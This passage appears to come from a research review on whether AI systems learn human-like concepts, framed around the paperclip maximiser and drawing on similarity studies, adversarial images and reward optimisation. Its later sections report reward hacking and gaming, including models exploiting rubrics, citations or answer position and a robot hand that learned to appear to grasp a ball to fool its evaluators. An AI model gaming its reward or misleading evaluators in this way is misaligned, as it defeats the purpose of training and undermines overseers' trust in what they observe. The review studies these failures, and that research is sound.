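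Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the boundaries of concepts are not fixed. For example, astronomers stopped calling Pluto a planet, and the morning star and the evening star turned out to be the same object. Hu defines a concept as a piece of an agent's experience that is related to the other pieces in such a way that the agent can recover any missing one from the rest. The simplest case is a parity bit, a digit that records whether a row of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. If any single digit is missing, the others determine it. For Hu, a good division into concepts adds little repetition to the description of the whole, and anything new is assigned to whichever existing concept gives the shorter description.

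Hu uses this to explain why people can pass concepts on so easily. We can teach someone what an avocado is with a few examples, without listing every avocado, because the learner already has similar experience and can work out the rest. It is much harder to explain a horse to people who have never seen a similar animal.

By this rule, the molecular speck would count as a paperclip if describing it as one saved enough text. Its shape would favour that description, but its inability to hold paper would weigh against it. The outcome would depend on the machine's experience, not on what the person asking for paperclips wanted.

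*Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) represents concepts as lists of numbers and communication as a linear map from one agent's list to another's. It doesn't assume that the two agents make the same predictions. Such a map can turn some concepts into zero. These concepts make up the map's *null space*, and they are lost in communication.

Suppose the speaker's list has two numbers, one for being clip-shaped and one for gripping paper. A paperclip is (1, 1) and the molecular speck is (1, 0). If the listener has no counterpart to gripping, the map sends both to the same place, and the listener can't tell which one the speaker asked for. The concept of gripping, (0, 1), disappears. The model describes this failure but doesn't predict when it will occur, because it takes the map as given. A theory like natural latents would have to explain why an AI's map did or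 didn't preserve gripping.

### How alien an AI's concepts might be

Wentworth thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about the danger of AI mostly because they disagree about the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's thoughts are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, took this as a rejection of the hypothesis and worked out what would follow if Yudkowsky were right.

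In the extreme case, nobody could translate human concepts into the AI's ontology. The AI could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what they meant. If it cared about keeping humans around, it would use its own concept of a human and replace us with whatever fit that concept using fewer resources, just as a paperclip maximiser would make whatever fit its concept of a paperclip with the least material and energy. Wentworth wrote that a 99 per cent chance of doom would seem reasonable to him in such a world. He put the probability that Yudkowsky was basically right about this at 10 to 20 per cent.

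Yudkowsky's reply was milder than his 2022 list. He expected the AI's ontology to have some "noticeable alignments" with ours for predicting the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected more divergence in concepts tied to action and to what can be done with things, and the most in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example was "easy to understand". A machine might have nothing like our sense of effort, and so no matching concept. He considered both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

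When a reader asked for more examples, another commenter gave "appealing" as a reflective concept and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. Someone else disputed the marriage example, since a priest and a lawyer may disagree about whether two people were ever married. Others doubted that human values were special in this respect. A person could learn what an alien species values by studying it, without sharing its feelings, and an AI could presumably learn about us in the same way.

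Wentworth later gave a similar answer, that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans, although an AI would not use it in its own thinking as we do. He also expected the first important uses of a powerful AI to be in science and engineering, where reflective concepts matter less.

One commenter argued that a completely alien AI would be less dangerous than people fear. If it couldn't understand our concepts, it couldn't read our textbooks either, and would have to rediscover science by slow experiments. This is a good argument against the most extreme version of the worry, but it doesn't apply to an AI that understands electrons perfectly and differs from us only about what is useful or pleasant.

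A paperclip falls somewhere in the middle of Yudkowsky's scale. Its shape and material are facts about the natural world. Its ability to grip paper concerns its use, and a machine without hands might group objects by quite different uses. Whether a clip is annoying to use depends on human fingers and patience.

Del Rivo, in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, expects advanced AI to keep roughly human concepts of everyday objects. Once a system can pick out dogs reliably, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use. Concepts in physics and mathematics are more likely to become alien, since our own have changed so much. Concepts invented for a particular purpose, such as the pawn in chess, are also more likely to become alien, because nobody would think of a pawn without the game.

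Paperclips have something in common with both dogs and pawns. Like pawns, they were invented for a purpose, and a mind that had never encountered paper would have little reason to think of them. But a paperclip has to grip paper, whereas any piece of wood can serve as a pawn if the players agree, so an outsider could work out a paperclip's purpose more easily than a pawn's.

Yudkowsky guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed mostly about whether machine learning could reliably point an AI at the goal its builders had in mind. He doubted that it could, even if a simple translation between the two ontologies existed. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect ordinary training to do this either. His hopes depended on other methods, such as finding the part of an AI that searches for plans and giving it a different target.

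## How closely machine concepts match human ones when measured

The theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which two ideal reasoners must share a concept. Researchers have to measure whether existing machines share our concepts, and they took their main method from psychology.

### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Suppose the objects are a paperclip, a staple and a safety pin. Someone thinking about holding sheets of paper together will pick the safety pin. Someone thinking about loops of wire that can be removed and reused will pick the staple. Someone thinking about sharp points will pick the paperclip, since it is the only one that leaves no holes. Each answer is reasonable and shows which properties mattered to the participant, who never has to define a paperclip.

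Which two objects people group together can depend on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which introduced the most widely used collection of these judgements, gives the example of a tomato and milk. They go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is a glass of wine, which has more in common with the milk.

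To turn choices into a map, a program gives every object a list of numbers, one for each dimension. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, written $x_i \cdot x_j$. The probability that a participant puts objects $i$ and $j$ together and rejects $k$ is

$$\frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

With invented scores for "used on paper", "looped wire" and "pierces things", the paperclip might have (1.5, 1, 0), the staple (1.5, 0, 1) and the safety pin (0, 1, 1). The clip and the staple have a similarity of 2.25, and the other two pairs have 1 each. The formula predicts that a participant will pick the safety pin as the odd one out 64 per cent of the time, and each of the others 18 per cent. For a participant who ignored whether the objects are used on paper, the figure for the safety pin would fall to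 16 per cent.

The program starts with random lists of numbers and adjusts them until they best predict the recorded choices. It allows no negative numbers and pushes most of the rest towards zero, so that each object has only a few properties. The dimensions have no preset meanings, so researchers look at the objects with the highest numbers on each one and give it a label such as "food" or "metal".

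The standard collection covers 1,854 objects, which form about 1.06 billion possible trios. People have judged about 4.7 million of these, so even if a paperclip, a staple and a safety pin are all among the objects, the chance that anyone has judged that trio is about 1 in 226. Most trios are also much easier to judge than that one. *Centaur* (2024), which presents a language model trained on records of psychology experiments, lists some real trials. In one, the participant saw a prune, nail polish and a diskette, and picked the diskette as the odd one out. In another, the participant picked the pug over a ladle and a water bottle.

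People often disagree with one another, so even a perfect model of the average person would predict individual choices only about two thirds of the time, compared with a third for guessing.

### Language models on ordinary objects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave two AI models the same trials that people had done. ChatGPT-3.5 was given descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 photographs of them. The researchers then made a map from each model's choices, with 66 dimensions to match an existing human map.

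All three maps group objects in much the same way. A simple program used each map to sort 1,112 of the objects into 18 broad categories. It was right 83 per cent of the time with ChatGPT's map, 78 per cent with Gemini's and 87 per cent with the human one, compared with about 10 per cent by chance.

Du and colleagues also found that the three systems shared 38 of the 66 dimensions. This count is generous because it treats two dimensions as shared if their correlation is above 0.2, and a correlation of 0.2 means that one accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in the other. At a threshold of 0.4, ChatGPT had 31 dimensions that matched a human one and Gemini had 42.

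The human map had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things that the models' maps lacked. The models divided some categories more finely than people did, with separate dimensions for vegetables and livestock, for example. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and found that models trained only on text did worst on features that depend on the senses and movement. Such a model might place a paperclip correctly among office supplies but represent poorly how it feels to slide one onto a page.

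The results also depend on how researchers obtain the map. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared maps from odd-one-out choices, lists of features and direct ratings of similarity. People's maps were similar across tasks, but the language model's maps varied more. The model's odd-one-out map accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the human odd-one-out map and 69 per cent of that in people's direct ratings.

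Researchers can also measure similarities from a model's internal activity, without asking it questions. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used this approach to predict people's odd-one-out choices, but its predictions fell short of the human limit, which it estimated at about 68 per cent.

Newer models may well do better than ChatGPT-3.5 and the first Gemini. Du and colleagues still found notable differences between GPT-4 and people, though they ran only 2,171 trials with it. Even so, there is strong evidence that language models group everyday objects roughly as we do, and it counts against the most extreme version of Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's thoughts would be utterly alien.

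### The same choice for different reasons

A machine can pick the same odd one out as people do, but for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for such cases in VGG-16, a neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Because the network can't answer questions, the researchers inferred its choices from the activity near its output. For each trio of photographs, they found the two that produced the most similar activity and counted the third as the odd one out. They did this for 20 million trios drawn from 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects.

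The network's map had 70 dimensions, compared with 68 in the human map. The correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.55, so one accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in the other. The human dimensions were mostly about what things are, such as food or technology, while far more of the network's were about how things look, or about a mixture of the two.

Even dimensions that seemed to match often differed in detail. Both maps had a dimension for animals, but the human one was high for animals of all kinds, while the network's was low for some animals and high for cages and wire mesh. The network's string dimension also included other thin, curvy objects. In a sizable fraction of trials, the network and people made the same choice based on different dimensions.

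This is the same problem as the wedding ring that passes for a paperclip, but in a real network. When a person and a machine both reject the safety pin, the person may be thinking of paper while the machine is responding to a shape in the photograph. We can therefore infer little from their agreement about what the machine would do with a photograph of a cage, or with a piece of curly wire.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a vision model's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched people's judgements. The training data and task mattered much more. The models represented food and animals well but sports equipment and royal objects badly.

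### Retraining on human judgements

If training determines the match, more training on human judgements should improve it. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tried this with a method called AligNet. There are far too few human judgements to retrain a large model directly, so the method works in three steps.

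The researchers first took a strong vision model and applied a single linear transformation to its map, so that the similarities reproduced both people's choices and how uncertain those choices were. The adjusted model, called the teacher, predicted 61.7 per cent of human choices, where the best achievable score was about 67 per cent. They then used the teacher to generate choices for a very large number of new trios from ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. Each trio had two pictures from one broad group and one from another. Finally, they retrained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's choices, with a penalty for straying too far from their original settings.

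To test the result, they collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people on three kinds of trial, which called for broad distinctions, fine distinctions, or distinctions between classes. The table shows how often the models picked the same object as most people.

| Kind of trial | One person with the majority | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
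| Fine differences within a category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Boundary between classes | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

The retrained models can exceed the figure for people because a good model of the average person matches the majority's choice more often than most individuals do. The biggest gains were in comparisons between broadly different things. Before retraining, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit because of similarities in colour, texture or background. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. The retrained models also learned new classes better from a single example in 32 of 40 tests.

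Individuals agreed with the majority 89 per cent of the time in the boundary trials, so most of these trials must have been fairly clear, unlike cases such as the molecular paperclip. Some models also did well on them before any retraining. A borderline case is one that divides people or that they have never considered. The teacher would still give an answer about a photograph of a microscopic clip, and a retrained model would copy it, though the answer would not be based on any human judgement of such an object.

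Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their method ignores context and treats everyone as having the same concepts. They also doubt that a perfect match with human judgement is always desirable, since our judgements contain mistakes and contradictions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) presents a newer method, CogAlign, that fits language models that process images to dimensions derived from human behaviour.

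### Typical and borderline members

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people don't treat all members of a category alike. A robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin, and a sticking plaster barely counts as clothing. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used classic experiments of this kind to test more than 40 language models on 1,049 items in 34 categories.

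In one study, researchers used a program to group items by the models' internal representations, then compared the groups with human categories on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical. The groups roughly matched the human categories, with models typically scoring about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, an older and much smaller model, reached 0.60. The researchers also checked whether typical members were closer to the name of their category, as "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2, so the models captured little of how typical people consider each member.

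Shani and colleagues think the reason is that models compress more than people do. They measure the cost of a grouping by the information it keeps about individual items, plus the spread of the items within each group. For $n$ items in groups of sizes $n_c$, the first part is

$$\log_2 n - \frac{1}{n}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c$$

bits. Eight fasteners in two groups of four cost 1 bit, and in four groups of two they cost 2. Larger groups are cheaper by this measure, but their members usually differ more, which raises the second part of the cost. Every grouping that came from a model had a lower total cost than the human categories.

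That comparison is partly unfair to people, because the program that grouped the models' concepts minimises the spread within each group, and nobody chose the human categories that way. The weak results on typicality are more convincing, but they concern the models' internal representations. A model might still give sensible answers if asked how typical a penguin is of birds. The study left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because it needed access to their internals.

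Colours show a similar pattern. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models handling both pictures and text name the most typical colours much as people do, but diverge on the others. The models sometimes gave the same colour different names on different objects.

When asked to name a member of a category, language models mostly give typical examples. *The One-Word Census* (2026) put such questions to 105 models and compared their answers with older surveys of people, which used a somewhat different procedure. Across 14 categories, the most popular answer made up an average of 75 per cent of the models' answers, but only 34 per cent of people's. When asked for a fruit, 14 per cent of people say "orange" first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were "orange". People had also given nearly all of the models' answers.

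Naming good examples of a concept doesn't show where it ends, however. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly, using made-up names. Thirty people and five models were shown a picture of an object called something like a "blomwich", then an altered version, and rated whether both could have that name, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7. Of the 90 objects, 30 were familiar, 30 were hybrids such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 resembled nothing in the real world. An image generator changed each one in up to twenty steps, for example by removing part after part. The people gave 2,400 ratings in total.

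People's and models' ratings largely followed the same pattern, falling most when parts were added or removed and much less when the colour or background changed. But the models kept applying the name long after people had stopped. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models were still between 4 and 6. By the last step, people rated altered versions of the new objects two points lower than altered versions of familiar ones, while the models rated the two similarly.

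The models' concepts were too broad, which is more dangerous in a maximiser than concepts that are too narrow. Resizing the object in the picture had almost no effect on the models' ratings. This only hints at how they would rate a molecule-sized paperclip, because a smaller picture doesn't necessarily show a smaller object.

Part of the effect may come from a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed one of the models pairs of completely different objects, it still gave a 6 in 30 per cent of cases. They also found faults in 18 of 100 altered pictures they checked by hand. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, and stronger models might not show it. But the results do show that a machine can rank changes almost exactly as people do and still put the cutoff in a different place.

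People disagree about real borderline cases too, sometimes in court. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, used 138 invented insurance disputes that turn on the ordinary meaning of a word, such as whether a GPS unit is a car "accessory". About 30 people judged each one. In another, a house insured against water from an "internal source" is damaged when a bathtub, full of paint, cracks. Only 17 per cent of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover.

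GPT-4 did best of the 15 models, and its answers accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in people's answers. With the most favourable cut-off, its answers predicted the majority verdict 83 per cent of the time, while always answering "covered" would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The models' answers also depended on the wording. The researchers asked each question in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or adding a "not". Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict with all nine wordings.

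Some of that inconsistency comes from trouble with negation, in questions like "do you disagree that he is not covered", rather than from the concept of an accessory. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the other models, giving the same verdict on at least eight of the nine wordings in about half the disputes. The researchers chose models with little training beyond predicting text, so the results are a poor guide to today's best systems. They are better evidence that learning from a vast amount of ordinary language doesn't by itself teach a model where people draw a concept's boundaries.

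### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The studies so far compare machines with people, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), from a group at MIT, compares machines with one another. It argues that neural networks with different designs, data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks recover more of the world that casts them as they improve. If this were true, a capable AI's concept of a paperclip would come from the same world as ours and might well match it.

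To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues look at neighbours. For each item $i$, they find the set $N_A(i)$ of the $k$ items that network $A$ places closest to it, and the corresponding set for network $B$. The score is the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

If four of the ten nearest neighbours of a paperclip photograph are the same in both networks, that photograph contributes 0.4. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers gave the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions.

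Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a range of tasks represented images more similarly to one another than weak ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations closer to those of vision models, although they were trained only on text. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons: fewer representations work for a network that has to do many tasks, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They acknowledge an important limit, since different senses carry different information and touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

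Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some common similarity scores rise with the size of the networks, even when the networks have nothing in common. When networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, more similarity arises by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a high score by chance is more likely with deeper networks. Two networks with 24 layers each give 576 comparisons.

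Their correction shuffles the data so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, then repeats the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. A real score counts only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. After this correction, the convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still agreed about which items were neighbours, since two unrelated networks would share only about $k/(n-1)$ of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours among $n$ items by chance, or 1 per cent for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. But they did not agree about how far away those neighbours were.

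That result limits what we could conclude about paperclips from the hypothesis. Two systems might both represent a staple as close to a paperclip but differ on whether it is close enough to count as one.

Agreement between vision and language models also weakens on finer distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that it nearly matched agreement within one medium on broad groups, but fell short on the order of items within a class. More detailed captions helped only up to a point, and better reasoning in recent language models no longer came with closer agreement with vision models. When the researchers compared a fixed number of each item's nearest neighbours, agreement fell as they added data, though *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) notes that it stays stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion. Matching the ten nearest items out of a million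 is a much stricter test than matching the ten nearest out of a thousand, and the stricter test resembles a question about odd paperclips. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), better performance goes with greater similarity only when researchers measure similarity by neighbours.

Philosophers raise a more basic objection in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which accepts that networks share a good deal of structure but denies that this supports the Platonic account. It argues that representations can't converge to the account's supposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events in the world, because a distribution isn't itself a representation.

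*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of similarity can't solve the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about what a mental state refers to. Suppose something in a network becomes active for every paperclip the network has been shown, and would also become active for a molecular clip. It might stand for "paperclip" and be mistaken about the molecular clip, or it might stand for "paperclip or molecular clip" and not be mistaken. The same similarities fit both descriptions, so two networks could match perfectly on every photograph in a collection without this settling what either one's concept includes.

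### Two maps from one model

The similarities between objects implied by a model's answers can differ from those in its internal activity. Du and colleagues compared the two using 48 common objects. For Qwen2-VL, a model that handles pictures and text, the correlation between them was only 0.38. The similarities in its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, but those in its internal activity only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a text model, the two sets of similarities were closer to each other, with a correlation of 0.55, and matched people's about equally well. The gap in Qwen2-VL is not very surprising, because the internal activity was taken from the part that processes images, and the rest of the model does further processing before it answers.

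This makes it harder to predict what such a model would build. In the odd-one-out task, a model only has to identify which objects are alike. If it had to manufacture paperclips, it might rely on the map behind its answers, the cruder map in its image processing, or a score that uses neither.

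## Experiments that push a learned concept beyond its examples

The similarity studies used photographs and words from ordinary life. A paperclip maximiser would soon move beyond ordinary objects, because it would look for whatever fits its concept and takes the fewest resources to make. It might search for the thing that best fits its concept and end up with something no person would call a paperclip. Or it might move into surroundings where some objects have only one of two properties that always occurred together in training, such as being shiny and gripping paper. Researchers have produced both failures in real systems and tested remedies for them.

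### Images that fool a classifier

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes a search for the images that two neural networks rated highest. AlexNet had learned from 1.3 million examples to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and LeNet had learned to read handwritten digits. The search imitated evolution by starting with random images, altering them at random, and keeping the image that the network had scored highest so far for each class.

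Within 50 generations, the search found static that LeNet classified as particular digits with 99.99 per cent confidence, though no person would see digits in it. Static worked less well on AlexNet. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only about 22 per cent, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99 per cent. Images built from regular shapes and repeated patterns fooled AlexNet much more easily, with a median confidence of 88 per cent after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs.

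Some of the regular images share features with their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. AlexNet had only needed to tell its classes apart, so it could identify a class by a feature that none of the other 999 shared. Repeating the feature often raised the score slightly. A search for the best "paperclip" might therefore end with a sheet of paper covered in silver curves.

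When people chose which images to keep, the same kind of image generator produced pictures that both people and networks could recognise. The search could therefore have found recognisable pictures, but selecting images by the network's scores didn't lead to them.

To correct the network's mistakes, Nguyen and colleagues put the fooling images into a new class and trained a new network on the enlarged collection. The retrained digit networks learned to reject those images, but a new search found others that fooled them, even after many rounds. AlexNet's dog and cat classes were harder to fool than the rest. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that this might be because AlexNet was trained on so many pictures of dogs and cats. It might also be because the collection has so many breeds that an image resembling one kind of dog also scores for several others, so it can't reach high confidence for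 any of them.

AlexNet's top-ranked label was wrong for more than 40 per cent of photographs, which leaves open whether better networks have the same weakness. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested ten visual networks, five of which had trained on larger collections. A *model metamer* is an artificial image or sound that produces almost the same activity in a network as a natural one. To make one, the researchers recorded the activity at one stage of a network as it processed a photograph, then adjusted random noise until it produced matching activity at that stage. The later stages take their input from that stage, so their activity matched too, and the network classified the artificial image the same way as the photograph.

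People then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. They did steadily worse on metamers from later stages, and were close to guessing on those from the latest stages. This held for all ten networks. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results.

Metamers are more worrying than fooling images in one respect, because researchers found them without searching for extreme scores. If a machine's goal depended only on the later stages of such a network, a paperclip and its metamer would satisfy the goal equally well, and the machine would make whichever was easier. Even a machine whose goal was to make just one paperclip could go wrong in this way.

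Training on larger collections of photographs or without labels did not close the gap. Some changes to a network's training or design made its metamers easier to recognise, but in every network late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural images. Feather and colleagues found that people tended to recognise the metamers that other networks also recognised. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, and a second network would catch many of its errors. It wouldn't catch all of them, since Nguyen and colleagues found images that two networks both accepted with 99.99 per cent confidence.

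### Optimising a model of what people prefer

Developers often train language models using a *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model has a learned concept of a good answer, and the training is a search for whatever best fits that concept.

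Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of what such a search does. Human judgements of every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models' scores.

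The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. The simplest method generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the gain in gold score was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's original ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance. If picking the best of 100 answers gave the largest gain, for example, the formula predicts that the gain would be gone at about five million answers. Beyond that, the winner would be worse than an answer taken at random. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, $\log d$ replaces the second $d$.

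Gao and colleagues concluded that the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the smaller reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may learn that length is good and keep rewarding it after the extra words stop helping. Random errors in the model's scores would not explain the fall. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves with equal variance, half of any rise in the score would be real, so true quality would keep rising, only more slowly than the score.

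Larger reward models did better, and so did those trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did barely better than guessing. The size of the language model made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) reached its best gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, but in this experiment the penalty worked much like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

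Direct methods train the language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well when GPT-4 judges quality.

More data improves results slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, where Gao's had 6 billion, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain is proportional to this, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only 40 per cent, and doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. A plain logarithm fitted the main experiment almost as well, and would put the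 last figure at a million. In the paper's theory, the problem resembles picking the largest of many random draws from a bell curve, where each extra draw is less likely than the last to beat the best so far.

The same divergence appears in recent training runs outside experiments designed to measure it. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model trained on medical questions was rewarded for meeting a list of written criteria. On an unfamiliar set of questions, its true score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score it was optimising kept rising to 72 per cent. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that could earn points for searching a lot, giving citations that looked well grounded and using the right format. Its reward rose to about 0.50 as its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The fault in that case was in a written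 score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a fault in a learned one, a reward model that had learned to favour answers containing apologies.

The decline can start almost immediately. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on legal reasoning lost 141 correct answers out of 320 and gained only 4, while its answers grew longer and included more citations and legal jargon. On a separate test of 84 questions, its accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent between training steps 15 and 45. The model had barely moved from its starting point as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a limit on that distance would probably not have prevented the damage.

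However, an imperfect score doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every true score makes them all wrong but doesn't change which answer scores highest. Depending on where the errors lie, true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Developers can collect new comparisons as the answers change and retrain the reward model on them. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao's formula for reinforcement learning predicts that $k$ rounds of retraining add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. The first ten rounds would then add as much as the next ninety. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of ways models get high scores that defeat the scores' purpose, later work also found that retraining slows the problem with diminishing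 gains. The survey reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better on tests, but that their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a language model optimises against them.

None of these remedies would help if people's own judgements were wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have trained the reward model to give the trick high scores more reliably.

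### The coin at the end of the level

A learner can also go wrong without searching for extremes, if two concepts agree throughout training but differ in a new setting. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character must get past obstacles and monsters to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent received 10 points for collecting the coin and no points for anything else.

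When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went skilfully to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers intended. The reward was correct in every training level, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points there, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other.

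The agent may have had more than one wrong goal. The researchers found that the component that chose actions and the one that predicted future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. A machine's concept of a paperclip might likewise differ between the part that makes plans and the part that evaluates them.

In a second experiment, it is less clear that the agent made a mistake. It learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether it had the right goal depends on whether its designers wanted lines or yellow things, and nothing in its training favoured either answer. An agent rewarded for making steel paperclips would be in the same position if it later had to choose between plastic paperclips and steel staples.

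### From a game to language models

The CoinRun agent was a small network trained only on its game, so it had no information about what coins are for. Language models start with a lot of information about what people want. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) gave several of them a similar test in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, and rewarded the models for answering correctly.

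Many of the models learned to pick A. On new questions with the answers in random positions, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent, and it chose A 94 per cent of the time. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99 per cent of the time after this training, compared with 33 per cent after the same training with shuffled answers. But the larger Qwen models kept high accuracy and seldom defaulted to A. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.1-8B is larger than several models that did better.

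Some models worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. Qwen2.5-3B did this on 66 per cent of the test questions according to GPT-4.1-mini, which judged the reasoning, but on only 19 per cent according to a simple check of the final number. The exact rate is uncertain, but in these cases the model could still solve the problem.

The habit also spread to other subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 77 per cent of general-knowledge questions, up from 27 per cent. On a moral question, it chose the harmful option 84 per cent of the time when that option was in position A and never when it was in position B. The moral result comes from a single question asked 50 times for each version, so it shows how far the habit reached, not that the model had acquired bad values.

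In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which the failure is easier to follow. They trained Gemma 3 1B to answer as one of two characters, chosen about equally often. "Alice" answers correctly when a question carries the label A and refuses when it carries the label B. "Bob" does the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers on A-labelled questions only, which raised accuracy on those questions from 40 to 63 per cent. When the same questions carried the label B, accuracy fell from 40 per cent to zero. The model could still answer them, but the training had made it answer as Alice every time.

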